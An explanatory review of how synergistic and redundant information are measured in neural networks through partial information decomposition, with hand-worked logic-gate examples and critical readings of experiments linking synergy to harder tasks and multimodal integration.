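# How synergistic information grows in neural networks as they learn harder tasks and combine several kinds of input

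## Synergy and redundancy among units, and how they are computed

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to it, and passes on the result as its own activation. Training changes the weights until the network does its task well. The activations then carry information about the input, which researchers divide into three kinds. Unique information is present in one unit and no other. Redundant information is present in each of several units, so any one of them would be enough. Synergistic information exists only in a combination of units, as when neither of two units alone gives any information about a feature of the input but the two together determine it.

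If one of two units fails, information they held redundantly survives in the other, but information they held synergistically is lost. However, redundant copies take up units that could have carried something else, while the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of units. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe this as a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. Experiments on small networks suggest that a network holds a larger share of its information as synergy when it must combine more inputs or handle several kinds of input (modalities).

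Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, used brain imaging to split the interactions between regions of the human brain into redundant and synergistic parts. Redundant interactions were mainly associated with processing sensation and movement. Synergistic ones were associated with complex cognition, in the association cortices that combine signals from several senses, and were stronger in humans than in other primates. Synergy also occurs lower in the cortical hierarchy. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* found it in the auditory cortex, using electrical recordings from five marmosets listening to sequences of tones. Because mapping where synergy occurs in a brain cannot explain what produced it, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information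 supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, asked how and why a learning system becomes synergistic. They studied artificial networks, where the experimenter sets the task and can read every unit. Four of the researchers on the 2022 study also worked on this one, which chose its measures partly because earlier work had applied them to neural data.

### Mutual information

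All of these quantities rest on mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced when he founded information theory in the 1940s. It starts from surprise. An outcome y with probability p(y) has a surprise of log₂ 1/p(y): a certain outcome has none, and a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The average surprise of a variable Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ 1/p(y),

and it measures how uncertain an observer is about Y before seeing it. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which seeing X reduces that uncertainty, on average:

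I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip. If X is an exact copy of Y, no uncertainty remains and I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong 11 per cent of the time, I(X;Y) is about half a bit, and if X is independent of Y, it is zero. I(X;Y) is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects any kind of dependence, linear or not.

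X can also be a group of variables. The information that two units X₁ and X₂ together carry about Y is I(X₁,X₂;Y). The variables that carry the information are usually called sources, and the variable it is about is called the target. These terms don't imply cause and effect. Any variable can be the target, and the result generally depends on which one the researcher picks.

### The partial information decomposition

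Mutual information gives the total for the pair and the total for each unit. It does not tell whether the units overlap or cooperate. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to split the joint information of two sources into four parts: redundant information R, which either source provides alone; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information S, which an observer gets only from both. The framework is the partial information decomposition, or PID. The parts have to add up to the mutual informations, which gives

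I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

An experimenter can estimate everything on the left from data. On the right there are four unknowns, and there are only three equations. Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = S − R,

so that Shannon's theory fixes the difference between synergy and redundancy and leaves the size of each open. Neuroscientists had long used this difference, under the name of interaction information, as a measure of synergy by itself. Williams and Beer showed what goes wrong. They construct a case in which two sources provide half a bit redundantly and half a bit synergistically, and the measure comes out at zero, as though nothing were going on between the sources.

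The equations limit the redundancy R because none of the four parts may be negative. If R exceeded the information in the weaker source, that source's unique part would fall below zero. Within these limits, R depends on how shared information is defined. Choosing a definition fixes the whole decomposition, because any one of the four quantities determines the other three.

### Two rules for redundancy

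The simplest choice is the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule. It sets redundancy equal to the information held by the less informative source:

R = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }.

The weaker source then has no unique information. Synergy becomes the joint information minus what the stronger source provides, which is whatever the weaker source adds for an observer who already knows the stronger one. With two sources, MMI gives the largest redundancy of any rule that keeps the parts non-negative. Since the equations fix S − R, it also gives the largest synergy. MMI compares only amounts of information, so it counts two sources with equal amounts of quite different information as redundant.

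Williams and Beer's own rule, I_min, looks a little closer. Two sources can provide the same average amount while being informative about different outcomes, so I_min works outcome by outcome. For each value y of the target it computes the specific information of a source, which is the average drop in the surprise of y from knowing that source:

I(X;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) [ log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y|x) ], summed over the values x of the source.

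It then takes the smaller of the two sources' values for that outcome, and averages the result over all outcomes:

R = Σ p(y) min{ I(X₁;Y=y), I(X₂;Y=y) }, summed over the values y of the target.

An example from Williams and Beer shows how MMI and I_min differ. The target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The source X₁ is 1 exactly when the target is 2, and X₂ is 1 exactly when the target is 1. Each source alone carries 0.918 bits, and together they identify the target completely, which takes 1.585 bits. Because the two sources carry equal amounts, MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.667 bits of synergy. I_min also accounts for which value each source detects. It gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, because either source at least narrows three possibilities to two. It also gives 0.333 bits unique to each source and 0.333 bits of synergy, half as much synergy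 as MMI gives.

Neither rule is settled. Theorists have proposed many others, drawing on ideas about sharing from game theory, cryptography and neuroscience, and some of the properties they want a rule to have contradict each other. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) systematically reviews which of these properties can hold together. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no rule is best everywhere and that researchers have to choose one to suit their data and problem. Proca and colleagues say that neither MMI nor I_min has a meaningful operational interpretation, meaning that its values do not correspond to a payoff in some game or a rate of compression over some channel, as those of certain other rules do. They use them anyway because both give synergy through a short formula even when there are many sources, and they compute everything with both as a check.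 The two rules agreed in all their experimental settings, with MMI giving slightly higher synergy, as expected. Because the rules are closely related, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a rule built on a different idea would be.

### Three gates worked by hand

Logic gates make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let a gate's inputs, X₁ and X₂, be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y be its output.

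The COPY gate outputs X₁ and ignores X₂. X₁ determines Y, so I(X₁;Y) is 1 bit, and knowing both inputs also gives 1 bit. X₂, the weaker source, has no information about Y, so redundancy is zero. The first equation then gives U₁ = 1, the second gives U₂ = 0, and the third gives S = 0, so the gate's 1 bit of information is all unique to X₁.

The XOR (exclusive-or) gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If X₁ is 1, the output Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because X₂ is a fair coin flip. The same holds for X₂, so each input alone provides zero bits about Y, while the two together provide 1 bit. R, U₁ and U₂ are therefore all zero, and the full bit is synergy.

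In both of these gates, at least one source provides no information on its own, so redundancy is zero under every rule that keeps the parts non-negative. Proca and colleagues begin their experiments with COPY and XOR largely because the kind of information each task requires is known beforehand.

AND, the harder case, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so Y is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4. Its entropy is ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ 4/3 = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 bits, and since the inputs determine the output, this is also the joint information. If X₁ is 0, the output must be 0 and no uncertainty remains, while if X₁ is 1, the output equals X₂, a fair coin, and one bit remains. On average half a bit remains, so I(X₁;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, I(X₂;Y) is also 0.311 bits.

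MMI sets redundancy to 0.311 bits, which is all the information each source provides, so there is no unique information. The remaining 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits is synergy. I_min gives the same split because the two inputs are equally informative about each outcome.

| Gate | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
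| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

(All values are in bits; the split follows the MMI rule.)

The values in the AND row depend partly on convention. The equations also allow a redundancy of zero, with 0.311 bits unique to each input and 0.189 bits of synergy. In one sense the inputs share nothing, because they are independent coin flips. But a 0 on either input alone settles that the output is 0, so in another sense they offer the same evidence. The data fix the difference between synergy and redundancy at 0.189 bits, but the synergy of 0.5 bits depends on the rule used to define redundancy.

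### Activations that vary continuously

A unit's activation can take any value in a range. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, worked out the decomposition for variables that follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. Mutual information between such variables depends only on their correlations. Two single variables with correlation r share ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)) bits.

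Barrett also gave the best justification for MMI. He proved that, for Gaussian variables and a target that is a single number, every rule reduces to MMI if its redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target separately. Several well-known proposals, including I_min, meet this condition. The proof does not cover a target made of several numbers, such as the state of a whole layer, and Riedl and Rosas warn that MMI may not suit more general settings.

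Barrett's calculations show that synergy can arise even when the target is a weighted sum of two sources plus noise, with no interaction between the sources. If the sources are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, each alone provides 0.208 bits and together they provide 0.5 bits, which is more than the sum. MMI gives a synergy of 0.292 bits. Barrett attributes the surplus to the logarithm in Shannon's formula, because each source removes a quarter of the target's variance and the two together remove half, but the bits do not add up in the same way. He also describes a source that has no correlation with the target but still contributes synergy because it helps explain the other source's value. For example, if one unit carries a signal mixed with noise and another carries only the noise, the second is useless alone but helps recover the signal from the first. Positive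 synergy therefore means that the sources provide more information together than either does alone, but not necessarily that the network computes anything like XOR.

### Why the calculations stop at pairs

With more than two sources, redundancy and synergy can combine. For example, unit 1 alone may provide the same information that units 2 and 3 provide only jointly, which makes that information redundant between a single unit and a synergistic pair. Williams and Beer showed how to list every such possibility. The number of terms is 1 for one source, 4 for two, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, and it exceeds 5 × 10²² for eight. A full decomposition is therefore infeasible even for a layer of ten units.

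There are several ways around this, and each gives something up. One is to compute only the two extreme terms for the whole group. Under MMI the redundancy of a group is the smallest amount that any single source provides, and its synergy is the smallest loss from leaving out any single source:

S = I(all sources;Y) − max I(all sources but one;Y).

Proca and colleagues call this the full-order measure. It takes little compute, but a single dispensable unit brings it to zero, however synergistic the other nine are.

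Another way is to compute one number for the balance of the group. The O-information does this. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σ [ H(Xᵢ) − H(all variables except Xᵢ) ],

with the sum running over all the variables. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does, and it has no target: every variable counts alike. For three variables it equals R − S, the familiar difference with its sign turned round. Its advantage shows in larger groups. Williams and Beer pointed out that the older interaction information fails with four variables. It gives +1 bit to four copies of one coin, which is pure redundancy, and +1 bit also to three coins together with their parity (whether the number of ones is odd), which is pure synergy. The O-information gives +2 for the copies and −2 for the parity. It still reports only a balance, so a group with a great deal of both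 can score near zero.

For their main results, Proca and colleagues apply the ordinary two-source decomposition to every pair of units and average over the pairs. This measures synergy and redundancy separately, but it misses information available only from three or more units together. In the parity example, any two of the three coins carry no information about the parity, so all three pairs score zero, although the three coins together carry a full bit.

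A further extension, integrated information decomposition, follows a pair of units through time. The sources are the states of the two units now, and the target is their joint state a moment later. At each time, information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives sixteen combinations. Researchers usually report as synergy the information that is available only from the two units together at both times. Luppi and colleagues applied this method to brain regions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied it to large language models, with attention heads as the units. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. The resulting values are not interchangeable with those of Proca and colleagues, whose target is a different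 set of units from the sources.

### How Proca and colleagues measure a network

The networks in these experiments are very small, with one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of ten units each. Each setting uses ten networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. After training, the weights are frozen and each network's activations on test inputs are recorded. All the information measures are computed from these recordings.

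The sources are the units of one layer, or the parts of the input, and the target is the joint activations of all units in the next layer. In a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations back in at each time step, the sources are the input and the hidden units at one step, and the target is the hidden layer at the next. A high synergy value means that pairs of units jointly predict the target's activations. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the task, so linking synergy to the task requires comparing networks that learned different tasks.

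Proca and colleagues compute redundancy and synergy with respect to the next layer for each pair of units in a layer, then average over the pairs. A layer of ten units has 45 pairs, and in the recurrent networks they average over a random sample of 45 pairs. They also compute each unit's mean synergy over all the pairs that include it, and use this to rank units when they want to know which ones a network can do without.

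Finally, they divide by the mutual information and publish the results as shares. In the gates above, synergy makes up all of the information for XOR, 62 per cent for AND (0.5 out of 0.811 bits) and none for COPY. Shares make it possible to compare networks with different amounts of mutual information, but the synergy share can rise without any new synergy. If the AND gate lost its 0.311 redundant bits and kept the other 0.5, its synergy share would rise from 62 to 100 per cent. One therefore cannot tell from the share alone whether synergy increased or the redundant and unique information decreased.

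Estimating probabilities from recorded activations is the least reliable step. For tasks with discrete inputs (the logic gates and a set of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional arena), Proca and colleagues divided the range of activations into bins and counted how often each joint state occurred. In the logic-gate networks they used three bins between 0 and 5, the range in which most activations fell, and kept the number of bins low so that each combination of states had enough samples. Because the result can depend on where the bin edges lie, they repeated the analysis with 3, 4, 5 and 10 bins that each held an equal number of samples, and found qualitatively similar results. They also avoided activation functions that flatten out at both ends, since earlier work had shown that these can make information appear to shrink during training.

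For decision-making tasks with continuous, noisy inputs, they use a Gaussian-copula estimator instead. It replaces each activation with its rank among all the recorded values of that unit, maps the ranks onto a bell curve, and applies the Gaussian formula to the correlations. Rescaling each unit this way doesn't change its mutual information with the others. But the Gaussian formula assumes that the rescaled units depend on one another as Gaussian variables do, so it misses other kinds of dependence. For example, it would miss an XOR between two units, because neither input correlates with the output.

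Proca and colleagues computed both the pairwise and the full-order measures on the logic gates. When the task or training conditions changed, both measures moved in the same direction. They preferred the pairwise version for the rest of the study because redundancy and synergy both show up more strongly at that scale, especially in small networks. They got similar results when they repeated the logic-gate experiments with layers of twenty units. They list the size of their networks as a limitation, since networks in practical use have thousands of units per layer or more.

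## Experiments that make a task harder

A task can be harder because the network has to combine more inputs to find the answer, or because the answer is the same but more steps separate a decision from its reward. Proca and colleagues built tasks of both kinds in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional arena with simulated physics for testing artificial agents on physical common sense. They then compared the synergy share of the networks that learned each task.

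### Logic gates in a simulated arena

In the arena, a network controls an agent and learns by reinforcement learning, which means it finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward, without examples of right answers. The agent stands on a platform with one pit in front and another behind. One pit contains a reward of 4 points and the other a "death zone" that subtracts 1 point. The agent cannot see into the pits beforehand, and reaching the reward or the death zone ends the episode.

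The agent can detect the barriers around it, which encode bits, with a wall as 0 and a cardboard box as 1. A logic gate applied to these bits determines which pit contains the reward. In the 2-bit XOR task, the bits are the barriers to the left and right, so the reward is in one pit when the barriers match and in the other when they differ. Three rays, pointing ahead, left and right, each return the type of object they hit and its distance. The network also receives the agent's health, velocity and position, which it doesn't need for choosing a pit. The information it needs is all available at the first step, so the task requires no memory. The networks are feedforward, with two hidden layers.

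Proca and colleagues made the 2-bit XOR task harder in two ways. The 3-bit XOR task adds a barrier in front of the agent, and the correct pit depends on the parity of all three bits. The Distance XOR tasks keep two bits but lengthen the platform to 10, 20 or 30 units, in an arena 40 units long, so the agent must move in the right direction for longer before it gets any reward. Some networks learned 2-bit XOR and then 3-bit XOR, while others learned 2-bit XOR and then the three distances in turn. Training on each task ended when the agent reached the maximum reward, or after 2 million steps. In a 2022 preprint of the study, the networks instead trained on the last task of each sequence for the full number of steps.

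To measure synergy at the input, they treated each ray as one source and the first layer as the target, and averaged over pairs of rays. For the rest of the network, they averaged over pairs of units as before. They tested every network on all the configurations in its sequence, including those it had not yet trained on, so that measurements before and after a new task used the same inputs.

When networks trained on 2-bit XOR went on to train on 3-bit XOR, their synergy share rose (P < 0.01, paired t-test), even though the agents never learned 3-bit XOR perfectly. Networks that trained only on 3-bit XOR also had a higher share than networks that trained only on 2-bit XOR. In the Distance XOR sequence, the agents learned every task, and the share did not change significantly. The results were similar when the sources were a ray and the agent's position instead of two rays.

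Proca and colleagues attribute the difference to the third source of information. On a longer platform, the network can ignore position, or link more positions to the same action, without combining anything new. In the text, they report significance levels but not the size of the rise. They give a sample size of 20 for these tests although they trained ten networks per setting, presumably because they counted each network at both points in training.

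### What the contrast supports

The Distance XOR sequence is a useful control. Both groups of networks learned 2-bit XOR and then another task, so learning a second task doesn't by itself explain why synergy rose in only one group. But the two sequences differ in more than the number of inputs. The agents mastered the longer platforms but not 3-bit XOR, so the 3-bit task was also harder. They probably trained longer on it too, because training stops early only if an agent reaches the maximum reward, and otherwise continues to 2 million steps. A better-matched comparison would lengthen the route until agents failed about as often as they do on 3-bit XOR. The two sequences were also tested separately, and finding a significant change in one but not the other does not establish that the changes differ, especially with ten networks per setting.

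Synergy rose in agents that had not mastered the task, which may be because doing better than chance on 3-bit XOR already requires all three inputs. Suppose the eight configurations of barriers are equally likely. A rule that uses only two of the barriers picks the right pit half the time and earns 1.5 points on average, the same as guessing. A rule that counts the boxes, and picks one pit for none or one and the other for two or three, can be right in six of the eight configurations. It then earns 2.75 points on average, against 4 for a perfect agent. A network could therefore improve by learning to combine three inputs without ever computing parity, so the rise in synergy isn't evidence that the network can solve the harder problem.

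The average synergy at the input can also rise without any single pair of rays becoming more synergistic, because it covers three pairs and only one of them (left and right) is relevant to 2-bit XOR. If a network trained on two bits gives little weight to the front ray, the two pairs that include it have almost no synergy. Once the front barrier matters, all three pairs can contribute. This is a real change in what the network combines, but it shows little more than that the network has started to use a third input. The hidden layers, where the sources are units, therefore provide more informative evidence.

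Synergy might also rise because the network has to carry more information, whether or not it has to combine it. Two independent barriers amount to 2 bits of input and three barriers to 3 bits, while the layers have ten units in both cases. Proca and colleagues suggest that a small network might become more synergistic when it has to encode more task-relevant information, because combinations of units offer more capacity than single units. To separate the two explanations, one could add a third barrier that the agent must remember or act on separately, or keep the tasks as they are and widen the layers. Proca and colleagues widened the layers only in the logic-gate experiments. Since the published values are shares, a rise in the synergistic share could also reflect a loss of redundant or unique information.

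Finally, the experiment adds only one kind of input, a third barrier that is a bit of the same type as the other two. It also uses XOR, where every input matters in every configuration. With AND, a single 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other inputs are, so a third input might well raise synergy less.

### Recurrent networks on four cognitive tasks

*Synergistic high-order statistics in a neural network is related to task complexity* (Ampuero, Díaz and Orio, 2025), a conference poster abstract, compares four different kinds of task from experimental psychology by training recurrent networks on one task each. In Go/NoGo, the network must respond to one signal but not to another. In negative patterning, it must respond to either of two stimuli alone but not to both together, a form of XOR. In temporal discrimination, it must compare time intervals. In context-dependent decision making, a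 cue indicates which stimulus the network should judge.

After training, Ampuero and colleagues fed each network a long input, either noise or a series of task inputs, and computed the O-information of its hidden units for every combination of 3 to 11 units. Their estimator uses the distances between neighbouring samples, so it doesn't require binning the data or assuming they are Gaussian. Trained networks were redundant in large groups of units and synergistic in small ones. Networks trained on the context-dependent task had more synergy, while those trained on Go/NoGo, the simplest of the four tasks, had more redundancy. The activity of networks with synergistic interactions also spanned more dimensions, as measured by how much of the variance the first five principal components explain. Pruning connections had no visible effect on these measures.

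This agrees with the Animal-AI result, in a different kind of network and with a different estimator. The context-dependent task requires a network to combine a cue with stimuli, while Go/NoGo can require only recognising one signal. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, including timing and number of inputs, and the abstract contains no effect sizes or number of networks. It also omits where negative patterning falls, which would be informative because that task needs only two stimuli but cannot be solved from either one alone. I would treat the result as weak support for the Animal-AI finding.

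### Reservoirs that forecast chaotic systems

Another way to vary difficulty is to keep the number of inputs fixed and change the problem. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, did this with six chaotic systems: the Lorenz attractor, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, and five systems found by the physicist Julien Sprott and labelled A, B, G, K and R. Each has three variables, and the network has to forecast all three for 1,000 time steps, feeding its own predictions back in as input.

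Their networks are reservoir computers. The reservoir is a recurrent network of 100 units whose connections stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the weights that read the output from it. They took the connections from a map of the human brain, in which each unit stands for one of 100 cortical regions. A genetic algorithm then evolved five settings, such as the density and overall strength of the connections. It repeatedly compared two reservoirs and changed the worse one, partly at random and partly by copying from the better one. Each run evolved a population of 100 reservoirs for 3,000 generations.

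Tolle and colleagues measured what they call causal emergence, using a quantity from an earlier paper by Rosas, Mediano and others. If V is the forecast and X₁ to X₁₀₀ are the units, then

ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V next),

with the sum running over all units. It is the information that the forecast provides about its own next value, minus what the units provide one by one. The forecast is computed from the units and cannot carry more than they do jointly. With only two units, ψ therefore cannot exceed the difference S − R, and a positive value means that synergy outweighs redundancy. With 100 units, any information that several of them share gets subtracted several times, so a negative ψ does not rule out synergy.

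When they evolved reservoirs for accurate forecasts, ψ rose as the error fell, in all ten populations and all six environments. When they evolved reservoirs for high ψ in the Lorenz environment, the error also fell, with occasional brief spikes. They also generated 4,000 reservoirs with random settings to check that the link was not limited to evolved reservoirs. In every environment, more than 80 per cent of the median reservoir's forecasts with positive ψ were successful, meaning that their average error was below a fixed threshold.

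The reverse held in only some environments. For Sprott B, G, K and R, most successful forecasts had a positive ψ. For Lorenz and Sprott A, a forecast could easily succeed without it. Evolved reservoirs also succeeded markedly more often in these two environments, so these were presumably the easier ones. Tolle and colleagues take this as a hint that networks depend more on emergent dynamics when the problem is harder. But they noticed the pattern after the fact, it rests on comparing two environments with four, and the environments differ in ways other than difficulty.

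They also tested whether ψ is related to the task. Shuffling the trained output weights made the forecasts worse and lowered ψ sharply, so ψ doesn't merely reflect smoothness in the output over time. In one reservoir, training on more data reduced the error and made ψ positive more often. Randomly connected reservoirs performed as well as those with brain-like wiring and had as much emergence. Reservoirs evolved for emergence in one environment sometimes did better in another than those evolved for performance, but not consistently.

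These results don't show that synergy causes good forecasts. Tolle and colleagues point out that no one can change a system's emergence while holding the rest of it fixed, and that their evolutionary process may have improved some hidden property that affects both emergence and forecasting. They also suggest, but didn't test, that synergy may rise as tasks get harder until the network reaches its capacity, then fall.

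### Evolved animats

The oldest of these experiments is the best at separating a task's difficulty from the need to combine information. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, evolved "animats", simulated creatures that play a game resembling Tetris. A block falls while drifting left or right, and the animat must catch or avoid it, depending on the block's size. The animat has two sensors with a gap between them, two motors, and at most four hidden units, all of which are either on or off. Each unit is a logic gate whose state depends on the units connected to it.

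Albantakis and colleagues evolved populations of 100 animats over 60,000 generations and traced 50 independent lines of descent for each of four tasks. The tasks differ in which block sizes the animat should catch, and fitness is the fraction of 128 blocks it handles correctly.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Mean final fitness | Lines with perfect final fitness (of 50) | Mean correlation of fitness with Φ |
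|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 82.9% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 79.5% | 0 | 0.50 |

In Task 1, a block of size 3 can cover both sensors at once and a block of size 1 cannot, so a single sensor reading can distinguish them. The animat needs memory only to work out which way the block is moving. In Task 2, neither block can cover both sensors, so the animat also needs memory to tell their sizes apart. Task 4 requires it to combine information from at least three time steps.

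Albantakis and colleagues measured integrated information, Φ, which comes from a theory of consciousness by Giulio Tononi, one of the paper's authors. Roughly, Φ is how much the causes and effects that a system's units specify for one another change when the system is cut where the cut matters least. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero. They also counted "concepts", which are units or groups of units whose causal role does not reduce to the roles of their parts.

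Φ and the number of concepts were higher in Task 4 than in Task 1 (P = 0.004 and 0.002), although the animats performed worse on Task 4. Among the seven fittest lines of Task 4, whose average fitness matched that of Task 1, Φ was higher than in any other task. Tasks 1 and 2 give a more informative comparison because the animats did equally well on both. Those that evolved on Task 2 had more concepts and a higher Φ (P = 0.019), so integration rose with the need for memory. The Animal-AI experiment did not match performance in this way.

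They then disabled one of the two sensors and evolved animats on Task 1 again. Mean fitness fell to 82.8 per cent, and Φ and the number of concepts rose to about the levels of Task 4. With one sensor, the animat had fewer inputs at any moment and had to combine more of them over time. Disabling one motor also raised Φ. Adding 1 per cent noise to the sensors did not change the average, although the 20 lines that coped best with the noise evolved more concepts.

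These results suggest that lengthening the route to an answer does not always leave synergy unchanged. In Distance XOR, the agent needs no information from earlier steps, and a longer platform only makes it repeat a choice, whereas the animats had to store earlier inputs and combine them with later ones. This kind of delay adds inputs to combine, even though they come through the same sensors. A version of Distance XOR in which the barriers disappeared after the first step would also force a network with memory to combine inputs over time.

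### Where the measures differ

All four studies found more synergy, or more of something related to it, where a network had to combine more information or forecast a less predictable system, but they measured different things. Φ is zero by definition unless the parts of a system affect one another in a loop, and pairwise synergy with respect to the next layer does not test for such loops. The feedforward networks of Proca and colleagues that learned 3-bit XOR would therefore have a Φ of zero however high their synergy share. Φ also takes into account every possible state of the animat's units, including those that never occur in the game, while the other measures use only recorded activity.

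The O-information and ψ both measure the balance between synergy and redundancy, so either can shift toward synergy simply because units duplicate one another less. This is one reason Tolle and colleagues looked separately at forecasts with a positive ψ instead of relying on the rise in ψ. The synergy share has a similar weakness. Among the recorded-activity measures, only the pairwise decomposition gives a separate figure for synergy, though it misses synergy among three or more units. The O-information covers larger groups, but without a target it may include synergy unrelated to what the network passes on.

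The studies are not fully independent. Luppi and Mediano worked on both the reservoir study and the one by Proca and colleagues, and both use methods from the same group of researchers. Albantakis and colleagues and Ampuero and colleagues are separate teams, so their results are stronger corroboration, even though one measured a different quantity and the other published only an abstract.

Albantakis and colleagues note that a network without any integration could solve any of their animat tasks if it had enough units and time. The animats had only four hidden units, which left little room for such a solution. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) attribute the advantage of a high Φ to the fact that integrated networks fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. The ten-unit layers of Proca and colleagues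 are small enough for the same limit to apply, but none of these experiments varied network size and task difficulty together. If capacity is what matters, the rise in synergy should shrink as the layers get wider. If the inverted U is right, synergy should also fall again once a task is far beyond what the network can learn. The partly learned 3-bit XOR and Task 4 both still had more synergy or integration than the easier tasks, so if there is a peak, these networks had not gone far past it.

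## Experiments with several tasks and several input modalities

Most of the networks so far learned one task, or several that used the same inputs. In their last experiment, Proca and colleagues studied networks that learn two tasks with different inputs and must remain able to do both. Their claim that synergy supports the integration of modalities depends largely on this experiment. In their networks, a modality is a group of inputs that stands in for a sense such as vision or hearing.

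### Pairs of decision tasks in a small recurrent network

Each network had one recurrent layer of ten units and learned from labeled examples. The tasks came from NeuroGym, a collection of neuroscience tasks adapted for artificial networks. A trial begins with a waiting period. Two noisy stimuli then arrive at the same time, and at the end the network must identify the stronger one. Because of the noise, it needs to accumulate evidence over many time steps.

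The four tasks differ in where stimuli appear and which ones count:

| Task | Stimuli in modality 1 | Stimuli in modality 2 | The network judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM1 | yes | no | modality 1 |
| DM2 | no | yes | modality 2 |
| CtxDM1 | yes | yes | modality 1 |
| CtxDM2 | yes | yes | modality 2 |

In the two contextual tasks (Ctx), stimuli in the other modality are distractors. An additional input, a binary cue, indicates the current trial's task.

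Proca and colleagues call two tasks congruent if the network judges the same modality in both. DM1 and CtxDM1 are congruent, as are DM2 and CtxDM2, and the other four pairs are incongruent. For each pair, they trained ten networks sequentially, with 40,000 steps on one task and then 40,000 on the other, and another ten on both tasks interleaved for 80,000 steps. They then recorded 100 test trials and computed the synergy share over 45 random pairs of sources, with the next state of the hidden layer as the target.

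For congruent pairs, accuracy and synergy did not differ significantly between interleaved and sequential training. For incongruent pairs, the networks fell into two clusters, with the interleaved networks having higher accuracy and a higher synergy share than the sequential ones. Among the interleaved networks, those that learned incongruent pairs had a higher synergy share than those that learned congruent pairs (P < 0.0001, 60 networks), both on average and for the individual pairs. As with the arena tasks, the text gives no synergy values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

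The sequential networks did worse because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a second task changes weights that the first task relied on. When a network learns DM1 and then DM2, the second half of training does not reinforce its response to modality 1, and by the end it processes mostly modality 2. Congruent pairs cause little forgetting because a network can do both tasks using only modality 1. Interleaving continues training on the first task throughout. Proca and colleagues therefore attribute the extra synergy to the ability to do two incongruent tasks at once, not merely to having been trained on both.

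Comparing the two training methods on the same pair of tasks is the cleaner part of this design, because the number of steps and the network size are also the same. But the networks with less synergy also fail half of their tasks, so differences in synergy cannot be separated from differences in accuracy. Proca and colleagues used none of the known methods for protecting old skills during sequential training. If a sequential network with such protection kept both tasks and had high synergy, this would support their reading. Comparing congruent with incongruent pairs is less clean, because those networks also receive different test inputs, and a network's synergy depends on its inputs as well as its weights.

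### What the networks have to combine

In all four tasks, the network judges one modality per trial while the other is either silent or a distraction, so it never has to combine the two within a trial. An incongruent pair can require the network to switch modalities, with the cue determining which one it should judge.

The synergy needed for switching between tasks can be calculated in a simplified version of CtxDM1 paired with CtxDM2. Let A be which stimulus is stronger in modality 1, B which is stronger in modality 2, and T the cue that determines whether the correct answer is A or B. Each is an independent fair coin flip. The cue alone provides no information about the answer. A and B without the cue provide half a bit, because they agree half the time, and only then is the answer known. All three together provide one bit, so the remaining half bit is synergy between the cue and the stimuli.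 Once the task is known, there is no synergy between the modalities, because the answer depends on only one of them.

Some other pairs need no cue. In a congruent pair, the network can always disregard the same modality. DM1 and DM2 form an incongruent pair, but only one modality carries stimuli in any trial, so a network can add the evidence from both and be right in both tasks, apart from noise. If synergy reflected switching, this pair should have about as much synergy as the congruent pairs. But Proca and colleagues report that synergy was consistently higher for the individual incongruent pairs.

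So switching is probably not the whole explanation. A network that learns DM1 and DM2 has to carry twice as many stimuli through its ten units as one that can discard a modality, so the extra synergy may come from limited capacity, as it may have with 3-bit XOR. The extra signals may also count as synergy under the MMI rule only because they are independent of one another. The Gaussian-copula estimator, which would miss an XOR between two units, may detect only part of a switch.

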